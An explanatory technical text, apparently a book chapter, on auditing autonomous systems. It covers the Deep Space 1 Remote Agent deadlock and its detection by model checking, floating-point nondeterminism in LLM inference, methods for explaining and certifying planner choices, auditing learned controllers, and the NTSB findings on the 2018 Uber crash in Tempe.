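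The team had prepared a cautious 12-hour trial and a six-day experiment. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) describes how the mission's other needs reduced this to a single two-day run. The shorter schedule left little slack between activities, and in tests the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that after the scenario was redesigned, the planner would run out of time at only about 0.5 per cent of possible start times. That is still about 14 minutes of start times over two days, so the team also prepared a procedure for that case.

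The run began on Monday 17 May. The engineers had an identical copy of the planner on the ground, and a graph showed them how deep each search had gone after each step. The planner in space backtracked much more than the copy had in a test the day before, but it still produced a correct plan. The engineers later traced the difference to a file of asteroid goals that was not the same on the spacecraft as on the ground, so the two planners had been solving slightly different problems.

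Nayak and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes to its goals. But the team had believed the conditions were practically identical, and comparing the two files before the run would have shown that they weren't. An auditor who had saved only the finished plan would have missed the clue, because the plan was correct and only the path of the search looked odd.

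At about 7 the next morning, the engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not ended the engine's thrust as planned. Messages from the spacecraft showed that the software was still running. According to Bernard and colleagues, the messages also ruled out a deliberate abort of the plan and a failure to send just one command. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan but could still accept low-level commands. The engineers used these to query the live system, then stopped the experiment once they had enough information. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a missing critical section, which is a stretch of code that a thread must complete before certain other threads may act.

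Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the fault in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Two threads in the executive took turns, each waiting for an event from the other and then signalling an event in return. A counter recorded how many times each event had occurred. Before waiting, a thread compared the counter with the value it had saved earlier, so that it wouldn't wait for an event that had already happened. The table uses invented counter values to show how this could go wrong.

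| Step | Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the counter for event 1 still at 4, its saved value, and decides to wait | Not running |
| 2 | Paused before it starts to wait | Signals event 1, which raises the counter to 5 but wakes nobody |
| 3 | Still paused | Finds no new event 2 and starts to wait for one |
| 4 | Starts to wait for event 1 without checking the counter again | Waiting |

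Thread A will not signal event 2 until another event 1 wakes it, and thread B will not signal event 1 until it receives event 2, so both wait forever in a deadlock. The fault is a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the threads run. A critical section around the check and the wait would have prevented it, because thread B could not have signalled between them.

The threads had raced thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking, and Havelund and colleagues put the system-level testing at more than 300 hours. The dangerous gap between the check and the wait is very short, and whether the computer switches threads then depends on what else it is doing.

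The engineers wrote a patch, and overnight they designed and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30 per cent of their objectives. On Wednesday the mission's managers approved the experiment but decided not to send the patch. They thought the team had not tested it enough, and that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. The team had handled earlier fixes in a similar way. Every change to the code required new tests of the whole system, and the project's review board had rejected six of the last ten proposed changes.

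The low estimate of the risk relied partly on ground tests, which had also failed to reveal the deadlock before the flight. The stronger arguments were the short duration and a tested procedure for achieving most of the objectives even if the deadlock recurred. It did not recur on Friday, but a message about the engine was lost on the way to Remote Agent, which was therefore wrong about the engine's state for the rest of the run. The error was harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message was lost.

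The engineers diagnosed the failure from Earth but, according to the project's own reports, never sent the fix to the spacecraft. *Very Remote Debugging* (Pal, 2007) quotes a programming book for the more dramatic popular version, in which the team fixed the running code from 100 million miles away.

### Searching every order of events

Replay is a poor way to find a fault like this. Engineers could have restarted the executive thousands of times with the same plan and inputs, and the threads would probably have run without conflict each time. Pecheur illustrates the problem in *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* with two processes that each read a shared number, add one, and write the result back. If the number starts at 0 and one process finishes before the other begins, the result is 2. If both read before either writes, the result is 1. The two reads and two writes can occur in six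 possible orders, of which two give 2 and four give 1, but a tester sees only the orders that happen to occur.

A model checker tries all of them. In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used a model checker called SPIN on part of the executive. They spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. They then checked properties such as "a task releases all of its locks before it terminates". A lock stops two tasks from, say, turning a camera on and off at the same time. Each check took from half a second to 20 seconds.

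Havelund and colleagues found five errors using SPIN. Four arose when events happened in an unexpected order, and the fifth only made some code run twice. One of the four had the same form as the fault that later occurred in space. A monitoring program checked for new events and then went to sleep, so it could miss an event that arrived between those two steps. They suggested fixing this with a critical section.

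The 1997 verification study found the same mistake that later caused the flight bug, but in another place, so Pecheur is not quite accurate when he credits verification in his slides with finding the flight bug itself two years early. Programmers wrote the code that failed in flight after the study had ended, and the study was meant to evaluate the technique, not to approve the software. Once an audit finds a mistake of this kind, somebody should look for the same pattern in the rest of the code, including code written later.

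After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team challenged the Ames group to find the error. On Friday 21 May the group received the executive's source code, knowing only that the fault involved "handshaking" communication between a planner process and an executive process. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others, who didn't know which lines the readers suspected most, wrote a simplified model in Java and translated it for SPIN. By Sunday morning, SPIN had detected the deadlock.

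The test was not quite blind, because of the hint and because members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. Reading the code had also narrowed the search before SPIN ran. But SPIN then produced a sequence of steps ending in a deadlock, which is stronger evidence than a suspicion from reading code.

When a timing fault doesn't reappear in a replay, an exhaustive analysis of the possible orders of events may still reveal it. This analysis shows only that a deadlock can happen, so the auditor also needs evidence that it did. For Deep Space 1, the evidence was that the executive had stopped while the rest of the software kept running. Suppose the hospital's door log showed that the door was open throughout, and the wheel log showed that the motors never received power. A race condition in the delivery robot's executive would then be a serious possibility, even after a hundred successful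 reruns.

A result is less conclusive when a model checker finds no errors. Ten threads with 100 possible states each can have up to 10²⁰ combined states, so engineers have to leave details out of the model. For example, Havelund and colleagues limited the event counter to values from 0 to 2, and they did not prove that their simplifications would preserve every error. The faults they found in their 1997 model were all in the real code, but the model could have missed others.

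### Replaying a neural network

Neural networks can also produce different outputs from the same input when the computer adds numbers in a different order. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

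Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks, split long sums among many cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis that the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes varying results in language models to changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the number of other people using the server can change the last digits of a result. Many people assume that results vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but in the analysis, one GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and produced exactly the same result each time.

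A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Even if the system always picks the most probable one, a rounding difference can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent in another. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the text can also change.

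Thinking Machines asked a large model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when they compared requests run alone with the same requests run in changing batches. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most of them had almost nothing in common.

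The differences can affect whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. Its answer lengths had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Models that answered more directly varied in accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on the same problems. Doing the arithmetic with 32 bits per number instead of 16 almost eliminated the variation.

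These results don't transfer directly to a robot's learned controller. A controller that runs on the robot's own computer and handles one observation at a time has a fixed batch size. If its output is a wheel speed, a difference in the last digit will rarely matter, so the auditor can feed in the recorded images and accept commands that agree within a small tolerance. The tolerance won't help if the controller picks between named actions, such as "door" and "detour", that are nearly tied.

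The type of GPU matters in both cases, because an auditor may not have the same one. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested Yuan and colleagues' 32-bit method on three types of GPU. In seven test multiplications, the results were never identical on all three, although the differences were usually too small to change a token. Cooper and colleagues then fixed the order of the additions, and all seven results matched bit for bit across the three GPUs. Their method was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the 32-bit one. It doesn't cover the network's other operations, so it can't guarantee the same final output.

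They also found an unrecorded input. One model's software inserted the current date into its instructions, so the text changed when tests ran past midnight. The change looked like a hardware effect and accounted for differences on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts. An auditor therefore needs the complete text that reached the model, not only what the user typed.

### The cost of making inference deterministic

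The usual way to make inference (running a trained network to get an output) deterministic on a shared server is to split each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the time to produce 1,000 short texts rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version. The company attributes much of the slowdown to software it had not yet optimised. The method itself is also somewhat slower, because the computer can no longer choose the fastest way of splitting the sums for each batch.

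On a shared server, one person's audit may slow down everyone's requests. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. The server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second because the whole batch had to use the slower, reproducible method. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed and then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. Only requests that need reproducible answers go through this check, and more than half of those never have to go back.

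*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy requests while the model generates text, and processes each prompt separately. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the usual deterministic method and 32.6 with CoRun. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an increase of only about 1.8 per cent in response time for a system with a fixed software stack and specially written GPU routines. These tests used different models, chips and baselines, so they don't give a single figure for how much determinism slows a system, but the slowdown depends heavily on the method.

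A setting labelled "deterministic" may not be enough for an audit. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. They varied the batch size, how the program divided a long prompt, and whether it reused stored calculations. vLLM's mode gave identical results in every comparison with one model, but both modes produced mismatches in every kind of test with another.

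Qin and colleagues then built an inference program and used machine-checked proofs to show that these variations can't change its results, provided that the compiler and the GPU work as assumed. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang. The guarantee also applies only while the model, software and hardware stay the same, so a hospital that wants to replay a decision years later would have to keep a working copy of all three. A reproducible answer can still be wrong, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always outputs zero is deterministic.

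If exact replay isn't possible, an auditor can still test a recorded output by giving the model the original input and the recorded tokens, then checking the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the system was set to take the most probable token, every recorded token should be the most probable or nearly tied for first. Rounding can't explain a recorded token with a probability of 2 per cent where another has 90 per cent. In that case, either the record is wrong or a different model, prompt or setting produced the text.

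## Establishing why the planner chose that plan

A successful replay shows that the planner chooses the route through the door when given the recorded inputs, but it doesn't show why. The auditor may want to know what each step contributes to the goal, why the planner rejected an alternative such as the detour, or whether the plan was optimal, as the planner reported. Each question needs different evidence.

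### What each step is for

The delivery plan's goal structure is a list of causal links, each connecting a step that makes a fact true to a step that needs it.

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, turn causal links into logical proofs. They write CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) when step *s* makes fact *p* true for step *s′*, and Nec(*s*) when step *s* is necessary. Two of their rules are

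CR(*s*, *g*, goal) ⇒ Nec(*s*),

CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) ∧ Nec(*s′*) ⇒ Nec(*s*).

A step is necessary if it achieves part of the goal or satisfies a precondition of another necessary step. "Deliver" is necessary because it achieves the goal, and "pick up medicine" is necessary because it satisfies a precondition of "deliver".

Causal links also explain the order of the steps. The robot picks up the medicine before moving to the corridor, even though the move doesn't require the medicine, because the pick-up needs "robot at pharmacy". The initial state supplies that condition and the move deletes it, so moving first would break the link.

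The word "necessary" can mislead an auditor. Seegebarth and colleagues call a step necessary if the plan containing it would fail without it. "Go through door" is necessary in this sense because it puts the robot in the ward, even though the detour would do the same. Their proofs therefore don't show why the planner chose the door over the detour.

There can also be far too many explanations. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their software on a plan with 26 actions, which a planner had produced by breaking down 21 broader tasks. The software found an average of 961 explanations for each of these 47 actions and tasks, and 8,147 for one of them. All the explanations were correct, so somebody has to decide which one a user should see. Seegebarth and colleagues suggested considering the explanation's length and what the user already knows, but left the choice to later research.

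### Why not the detour?

People who look at a plan mostly ask why it contains one choice and not another. An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90 per cent of all 168 asked for a contrastive explanation.

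To produce one, Krarup and colleagues turn the user's alternative into a constraint, add it to the model and run the planner again. For the delivery robot, the constraint is that the plan must include the detour. An engineer could encode this by adding a fact, "detour used", that only the detour makes true, and making it part of the goal. The planner then returns the optimal plan that takes the detour.

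| Part of the plan | Original plan | Plan with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up medicine | 1 | 1 |
| Move to corridor | 2 | 2 |
| Get from corridor to ward | 2 (door) | 5 (detour) |
| Deliver | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 9 |

The planner rejected the detour because its cost was 9 instead of 6, and the whole difference comes from the part between the corridor and the ward. If the new plan isn't what the user had in mind, they can add another constraint and try again.

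This method can also expose a planner's mistake. Every plan that satisfies the constraint is also a plan for the original task, so adding a constraint can never lower the minimum plan cost. If the second run had returned a plan with a cost of 5, the original plan could not have been optimal. A result of 9 is much weaker evidence that the original plan was optimal, because the planner might have missed a lower-cost plan both times.

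Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner largely agree on the actions, the initial state and the goal. In an audit, people often disagree about these. For example, removing "door open" from the initial state changes the task instead of constraining the plan, so the auditor has to make that change separately.

A later method, presented by Krarup, Coles and colleagues in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, looks for the part of the model that causes the difference in cost by removing details until the difference is as small as possible. For the delivery, removing the rule that the door must be open leaves the difference at 3. Giving both routes the same travel cost reduces it to zero, so travel cost explains all of it. According to *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, such explanations can reveal preferences and trade-offs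 hidden in a model. Here the auditor would learn that the age of the door reading played no part in the comparison. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) found in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* that people also leave out details when they explain such differences.

The evidence that contrastive explanations help users is modest. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024) compared 63 people who received explanations of schedules for appliances and a battery with 65 who didn't. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction was 5.72 with explanations and 5.34 without in one scenario, and 5.63 with and 5.02 without in the other. Both differences were statistically significant, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the schedules to understand. Satisfaction is also a poor measure for an audit, since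 a good explanation can make people satisfied with a bad schedule.

### Why an activity is missing from a schedule

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a NASA tool that shows science planners why an activity is missing from the Perseverance rover's schedule. Working on Earth, they enter the activities they want and the constraints on each, and a program called Copilot builds the schedule. Copilot uses the same greedy, priority-first algorithm as the rover's onboard planner, and it leaves out any activity for which it finds no suitable time.

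Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in the scheduling order at which the activity would have failed. Suppose the missing activity was sixteenth in the order. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with about half of the higher-priority activities and tries to add the missing one. If it fits, the conflict involves a later activity, and if it doesn't, the conflict involves one already included. Crosscheck halves the range each time, so it finds the failure point in about four runs. It then identifies the activity just before that point as the one in direct conflict.

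The next step is to identify which constraints conflict. Crosscheck finds when each constraint allows the activity and looks for a time they all share. This example uses invented times for a 20-minute activity.

| Constraint | Times that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Hours the science team permits | 10:00 to 12:00 |
| Dependency on another activity | 11:30 to 14:00 |
| Robotic arm is free | 9:00 to 11:00, and 13:00 to 15:00 |

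Any two of these constraints share enough time, but all three share none. Crosscheck checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and reports the smallest groups that conflict. The number of groups can double with each extra constraint, but Agrawal and colleagues never needed to check groups larger than three with realistic plans.

An activity can fail even when its constraints share a time, for example because it would drain the battery too far or because a heater it needs can't run at that hour. Crosscheck reports these reasons too. If the problem is energy, it lists the earlier activities that used the most. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this list includes activities from before the battery was last full, which can't have caused the shortage.

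The result is more practical than a comparison of two costs because people can see from it what they could change. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an activity that had to run at the same time as another, although both needed the same equipment. A science planner can't change the equipment but can remove the requirement that the two activities run together.

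NASA has used these tools in a real mission. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that, as of March 2021, Copilot was supporting the rover's daily operations and Crosscheck was part of the same ground system. There is less evidence of how well Crosscheck works. Agrawal and colleagues held weekly test sessions before the landing, and in most cases users could tell from Crosscheck's notes what to change, though some didn't know terms such as "valid intervals". This is the developers' own account, and it gives no figures on how often the users were right.

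Crosscheck also doesn't show that the missing activity was impossible to schedule. Copilot never moves an activity, so a different arrangement of the earlier activities might have left room for the missing one. To prove that no better plan exists, a planner has to rule out all the alternatives.

### Proving that nothing cheaper existed

The delivery robot's planner claims to find the cheapest plan. A certificate for that claim has to cover every possible plan, including those nobody thought to ask about. The method of Dold and colleagues uses an invariant, which is a property that stays true whatever the robot does. The property applies to pairs ⟨*s*, *k*⟩, where *s* is a state and *k* is the cost of reaching it. To prove that no plan costs less than a bound *B*, the certificate has to establish three lemmas:

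- Initial-state lemma: the property is true of the initial state at cost 0.
- Inductivity lemma: if the property is true of ⟨*s*, *k*⟩ and action *a* is applicable in *s*, it is also true of ⟨γ(*s*, *a*), *k* + c(*a*)⟩.
- Goal lemma: the property isn't true of any goal state with a cost below *B*.

Together, these lemmas rule out a lower-cost plan. The property is true at the start of any plan and stays true after each action, so it is still true when the plan reaches the goal. The goal lemma then implies that the plan's cost is at least *B*.

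The delivery task has seven reachable states, so the invariant fits in a table. A pair of state and cost has the property if the state is in the table and the cost is at least the minimum shown for that state.

| State (door open in all of them) | Minimum cost | Cost after each possible action |
|---|---|---|
| At pharmacy, no medicine | 0 | Pick up: 1; move: 2 |
| At pharmacy, with medicine | 1 | Pick up again: 2; move: 3 |
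| In corridor, no medicine | 2 | Door: 4; detour: 7 |
| In corridor, with medicine | 3 | Door: 5; detour: 8 |
| In ward, no medicine | 4 | None possible |
| In ward, with medicine | 5 | Deliver: 6 |
| In ward, medicine delivered | 6 | None possible |

The initial state is in the first row, and its minimum is 0, so the initial-state lemma holds. For the inductivity lemma, each cost in the last column must be at least the minimum for the state the action leads to. For example, going through the door with the medicine leads to a cost of 5 in a state whose minimum is 5. All nine entries meet this condition, and a robot that started with a higher cost would only arrive with a higher cost. Only the last row contains the goal, and its minimum is 6, so no plan for the delivery costs less than 6.

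A false claim would fail this test. Suppose the planner output the false claim that no plan costs less than 7. The minimum in the last row would have to rise to 7, so the minimum for being in the ward with the medicine would have to rise to 6. Working backwards gives 4 for the corridor with the medicine, 2 for the pharmacy with the medicine, and 1 for the initial state. But the initial state has a cost of 0, so the first lemma fails.

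The minimums don't have to be exact. The 4 for the ward without medicine could be 0, because the robot can do nothing from there. This helps with larger tasks, because a planner can prove its claim without working out the exact cost of reaching every state.

An invariant can also prove that no plan exists. Suppose the door is shut and the detour is closed for repairs. The invariant could be that the door is shut, the robot is outside the ward, and nobody has received the medicine. This is true at the start, and none of the remaining actions can make it false. It is false in every goal state, so the planner's report that the task is unsolvable is correct.

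Real tasks have too many states for a table, so Dold and colleagues write the invariant as inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. If *x* stands for "robot in corridor" and *y* for "robot has medicine", then *x* + *y* ≥ 2 means that both are true. The cost is written in binary, so "at least 3" becomes 4*b*₂ + 2*b*₁ + *b*₀ ≥ 3, where the *b*s are the cost's digits. The planner proves the lemmas in small steps, and an independent program called VeriPB checks each one. The verifier also confirms that the inequalities describe the original task, and it takes the plan's cost from a plan validator. An error in the planner therefore can't cause a false claim to be accepted, although an error in the checking software could.

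Dold and colleagues show how to produce certificates with A*, the most common search method for optimal planning. A* repeatedly explores the state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost. It finds the lowest-cost plan as long as no estimate is too high, so the certificate must also prove that none is. They cover two ways of making estimates. Pattern databases store the costs of a simplified task that ignores most of the facts. The other method, *h*ᵐᵃˣ, ignores delete effects and assumes that achieving several facts costs only as much as achieving the costliest one. In the delivery example, reaching the ward costs 4 and getting the medicine costs 1, so *h*ᵐᵃˣ counts only the 4. Adding 1 for the delivery itself gives an estimate of 5, which is below the true cost of 6.

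The researchers have not yet covered cost partitioning, a way of combining estimates that they consider perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning, but they expect their method to handle it.

They also did not measure how much certificates slow a planner down. They argue that the extra time is at most a constant multiple of the normal search time, but that multiple could be two or fifty. For comparison, *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports that producing certificates for a mathematical proof increased the running time from about 1 hour 54 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes. The certificates took up 14 gigabytes, took 33 minutes of processor time to check, and left out the steps that divided the problem into parts. Planning is well behind the field of SAT solvers, which are programs that test whether a logical formula can be true. The main competition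 for SAT solvers has required certificates for about a decade, according to *The Refutation Gap* (2026).

Traytel's *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (June 2026) uses the proof-checking program Isabelle to prove that a valid certificate rules out cheaper plans, and that a finished A* search with either kind of estimate yields a valid certificate. AI models did much of the work. According to the project's page, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, Claude Fable 5 wrote everything after the first main theorem with little help. The proofs don't cover the length of the certificates. They apply to a mathematical description of A*, so a real planner's code could still contain errors.

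The hospital's planner probably doesn't produce certificates, but an auditor can give the recorded task to one that does. The certificate is about the task, so it shows that 6 was the lowest possible cost no matter which planner found the plan.

### A correct choice under an incomplete model

A certificate can prove that the choice was right under the model, but not that the model was right. In the hospital, the plan through the door costs 6 only if the door is open. Suppose a shut door adds 10 to the cost, because someone has to find the robot and send it the other way. If *p* is the probability that the door is shut when the robot arrives, the expected cost is

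(1 − *p*) × 6 + *p* × 16 = 6 + 10*p*.

The detour has a cost of 9 either way. The two routes have the same expected cost when *p* is 0.3, and the detour is better on average when *p* is higher. The robot's model doesn't include *p*, so the contrastive explanation will still compare 9 with 6 and the certificate will still prove that 6 is the minimum. Both are correct, but the hospital can't determine from either one whether it should send its robots through that door.

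The auditor has to estimate *p* from other evidence, such as the door controller's log. Because the planner had a reading that showed the door open, a better estimate would be how often the door is shut about 13 minutes after such a reading, rather than the overall share of time it is shut. If that estimate is 5 per cent, the expected cost is 6.5 and the door was a sensible choice, even though it went badly this time.

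The extra cost of 10 also depends on how the executive responds to the shut door. If it had asked for a new plan there, the robot could have taken the detour for a total of 3 + 2 + 5 + 1 = 11, counting 2 for the failed attempt. That is only 5 more than the original plan, so the expected cost would be 6 + 5*p*, and the detour would be better only if *p* were above 0.6. With *p* at 0.4, the detour is therefore better only if the robot waits for help instead of replanning.

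The hospital might do better still by checking the door before the robot leaves. Suppose checking adds 1 to the plan's cost and the door then stays as it is. The total cost is 1 + 6 if the door is open and 1 + 9 if it is shut, so the expected cost is 7 + 3*p*.

| Probability that the door is shut | Door, with help if shut | Detour | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
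| 0.5 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 |

Checking has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.67. The planner could not have chosen it, because the model has no action for checking a door. A planner that handles probabilities could compare all three options, but someone would have to give it a reliable estimate of *p*.

### Explanations that don't report the search

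An explanation can be true of a plan without describing how the planner found it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) distinguish between explaining how an algorithm reached a decision and explaining why the decision follows from the knowledge behind it. Krarup and colleagues provide the second kind of explanation. Their method works with any planner, so, as they acknowledge, it can't directly answer questions about the planning process. Causal links can't directly answer those questions either if software works them out afterwards, as Seegebarth and colleagues suggest for planners that don't record them.

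Suppose the delivery planner had run out of time and returned the route through the door before considering the detour. Someone who later asked "why not the detour?" would still be told that it costs 9 instead of 6, and would reasonably conclude that the planner had compared the two routes. The explanation would be a rationalisation, and it would hide the possibility of the planner returning a worse route the next time it ran out of time.

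Koeman, Dennis and colleagues avoid this in *The "Why did you do that?" Button* by answering from a log of the program's actual decisions. Their software is for robots that choose among plans a programmer wrote in advance. It logs events such as a change in the robot's beliefs or the selection of a plan. A user can ask why the robot performed an action, learn which plan it belonged to, and then ask why the program selected that plan. The answers may be less impressive than a rationalisation, because by default the program takes the first suitable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. If the delivery robot worked this way, it might have chosen the door because that plan came first in the file.

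Nobody can read the whole log of a planner that examines millions of states, but an auditor can search it for a particular decision. In the delivery, both routes lead to the same state, in the ward with the medicine. The log might show that the planner reached this state through the door at a cost of 5, reached it again by the detour at a cost of 8, and discarded the second route. That entry would show that the planner compared the two. If the log does not include the detour, the auditor should check whether the planner ruled it out with an estimate or ran out of time.

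## Auditing a controller learned from data

Suppose the hospital replaces the planner with a learned controller. At 14:03:41 the robot is in the corridor with the medicine. The controller takes in the camera image, the request and the door sensor's last reading ("open", from 13:51:00), and outputs 0.62 for the door and 0.38 for the detour. The executive picks the higher number, and the robot drives up to a shut door and stops.

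An auditor can learn much less from these numbers than from the planner's costs of 6 and 9. Each cost was a sum of entries in a written model, so the auditor could trace the difference to one part of the route. The network computes the 0.62 through millions of unlabelled multiplications and additions. If the network learned from demonstrations, the number roughly estimates how often the demonstrators would have chosen the door in a situation that looked like this one. In any case, 0.62 isn't the probability that the door is open or that the robot will get through.

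### What remains of each audit step

| Audit step | Planner | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Model, believed state, goal, settings, plan | Inputs, weights, outputs |
| Plan validation | Check every precondition | No stated precondition |
| Divergence | Compare predicted and observed states | No predicted state |
| Replay | Same plan | Same two numbers, within a small tolerance |
| Why not the detour? | It costs 9 instead of 6 | It scored 0.38 instead of 0.62 |
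| Certificate | Proof that 6 is the minimum | None |

The record can be complete. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, take up a lot of space but change only with a new release, so the installer can archive the file and each run needs to record only its hash. The auditor also has to know whether the executive always takes the higher number or draws at random. If it draws at random, the same inputs would lead to the detour 38 per cent of the time, so the record also needs the random seed. Hash chains and checkpoints work as before. Replay does too, apart from the rounding differences that can affect any network.

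To validate a learned controller, an auditor can write a rule such as "never drive at a shut door" and test the controller against it. But breaking that rule only means the controller did something the auditor wouldn't have done, whereas a plan that violates a precondition contradicts the planner's own model. Similarly, the auditor may expect the robot to reach the ward within a minute, but the controller made no such prediction.

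Diagnosis in Reiter's sense requires a description of how each component behaves when it works. The drive and the door sensor still have such descriptions, but the network's only exact description is its weights. By that standard the network worked perfectly, because it computed what the weights determine. An auditor can't treat it as possibly faulty until somebody specifies which action it should have chosen.

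The auditor does gain a picture of the corridor, which is among the controller's inputs. The only fact about the door in the planner's record was "door open". If the picture shows the door shut at 14:03:41, the auditor no longer needs a drive failure to explain the stop, but has to explain why the network selected a door that the camera showed to be shut.

### Tempe, 2018

How much an auditor can find out depends on whether the system produces readable data between sensing and control. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted into an automated test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's learned perception software classified nearby objects, and a separate stage predicted their paths and planned the car's motion. The data passed between the two survived, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists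 them in chronological order.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
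| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The planning stage normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. The software therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. It also assigned each object a goal based on its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalking.

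The system planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The car was about 22 metres away from her and travelling at 43 mph. Stopping from that speed takes at least 26 metres at 7 m/s², the maximum braking Uber allowed. Uber was also worried about violent braking for false alarms, so it had programmed "action suppression", a one-second delay in which the system held back its braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. When the delay ended, the system still couldn't avoid the collision, so by design it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

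An auditor can treat this record much like a planner's. The classifications are part of the believed state, and the predicted paths can be compared with what happened. The predictions were already wrong at 5.2 seconds, when the system predicted that a moving woman would stay where she was. The rules about tracking history, goals and braking are written down, so engineers could find each one and change it. But the timeline doesn't explain why the perception software, which was learned from data, took her for a vehicle and then a bicycle.

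Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. This kind of test is useful, but Uber was testing its own software, and the new version contained many changes. Running the old software with one change at a time would have shown which changes mattered.

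The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its inadequate supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. The NTSB doesn't assign blame or legal liability.

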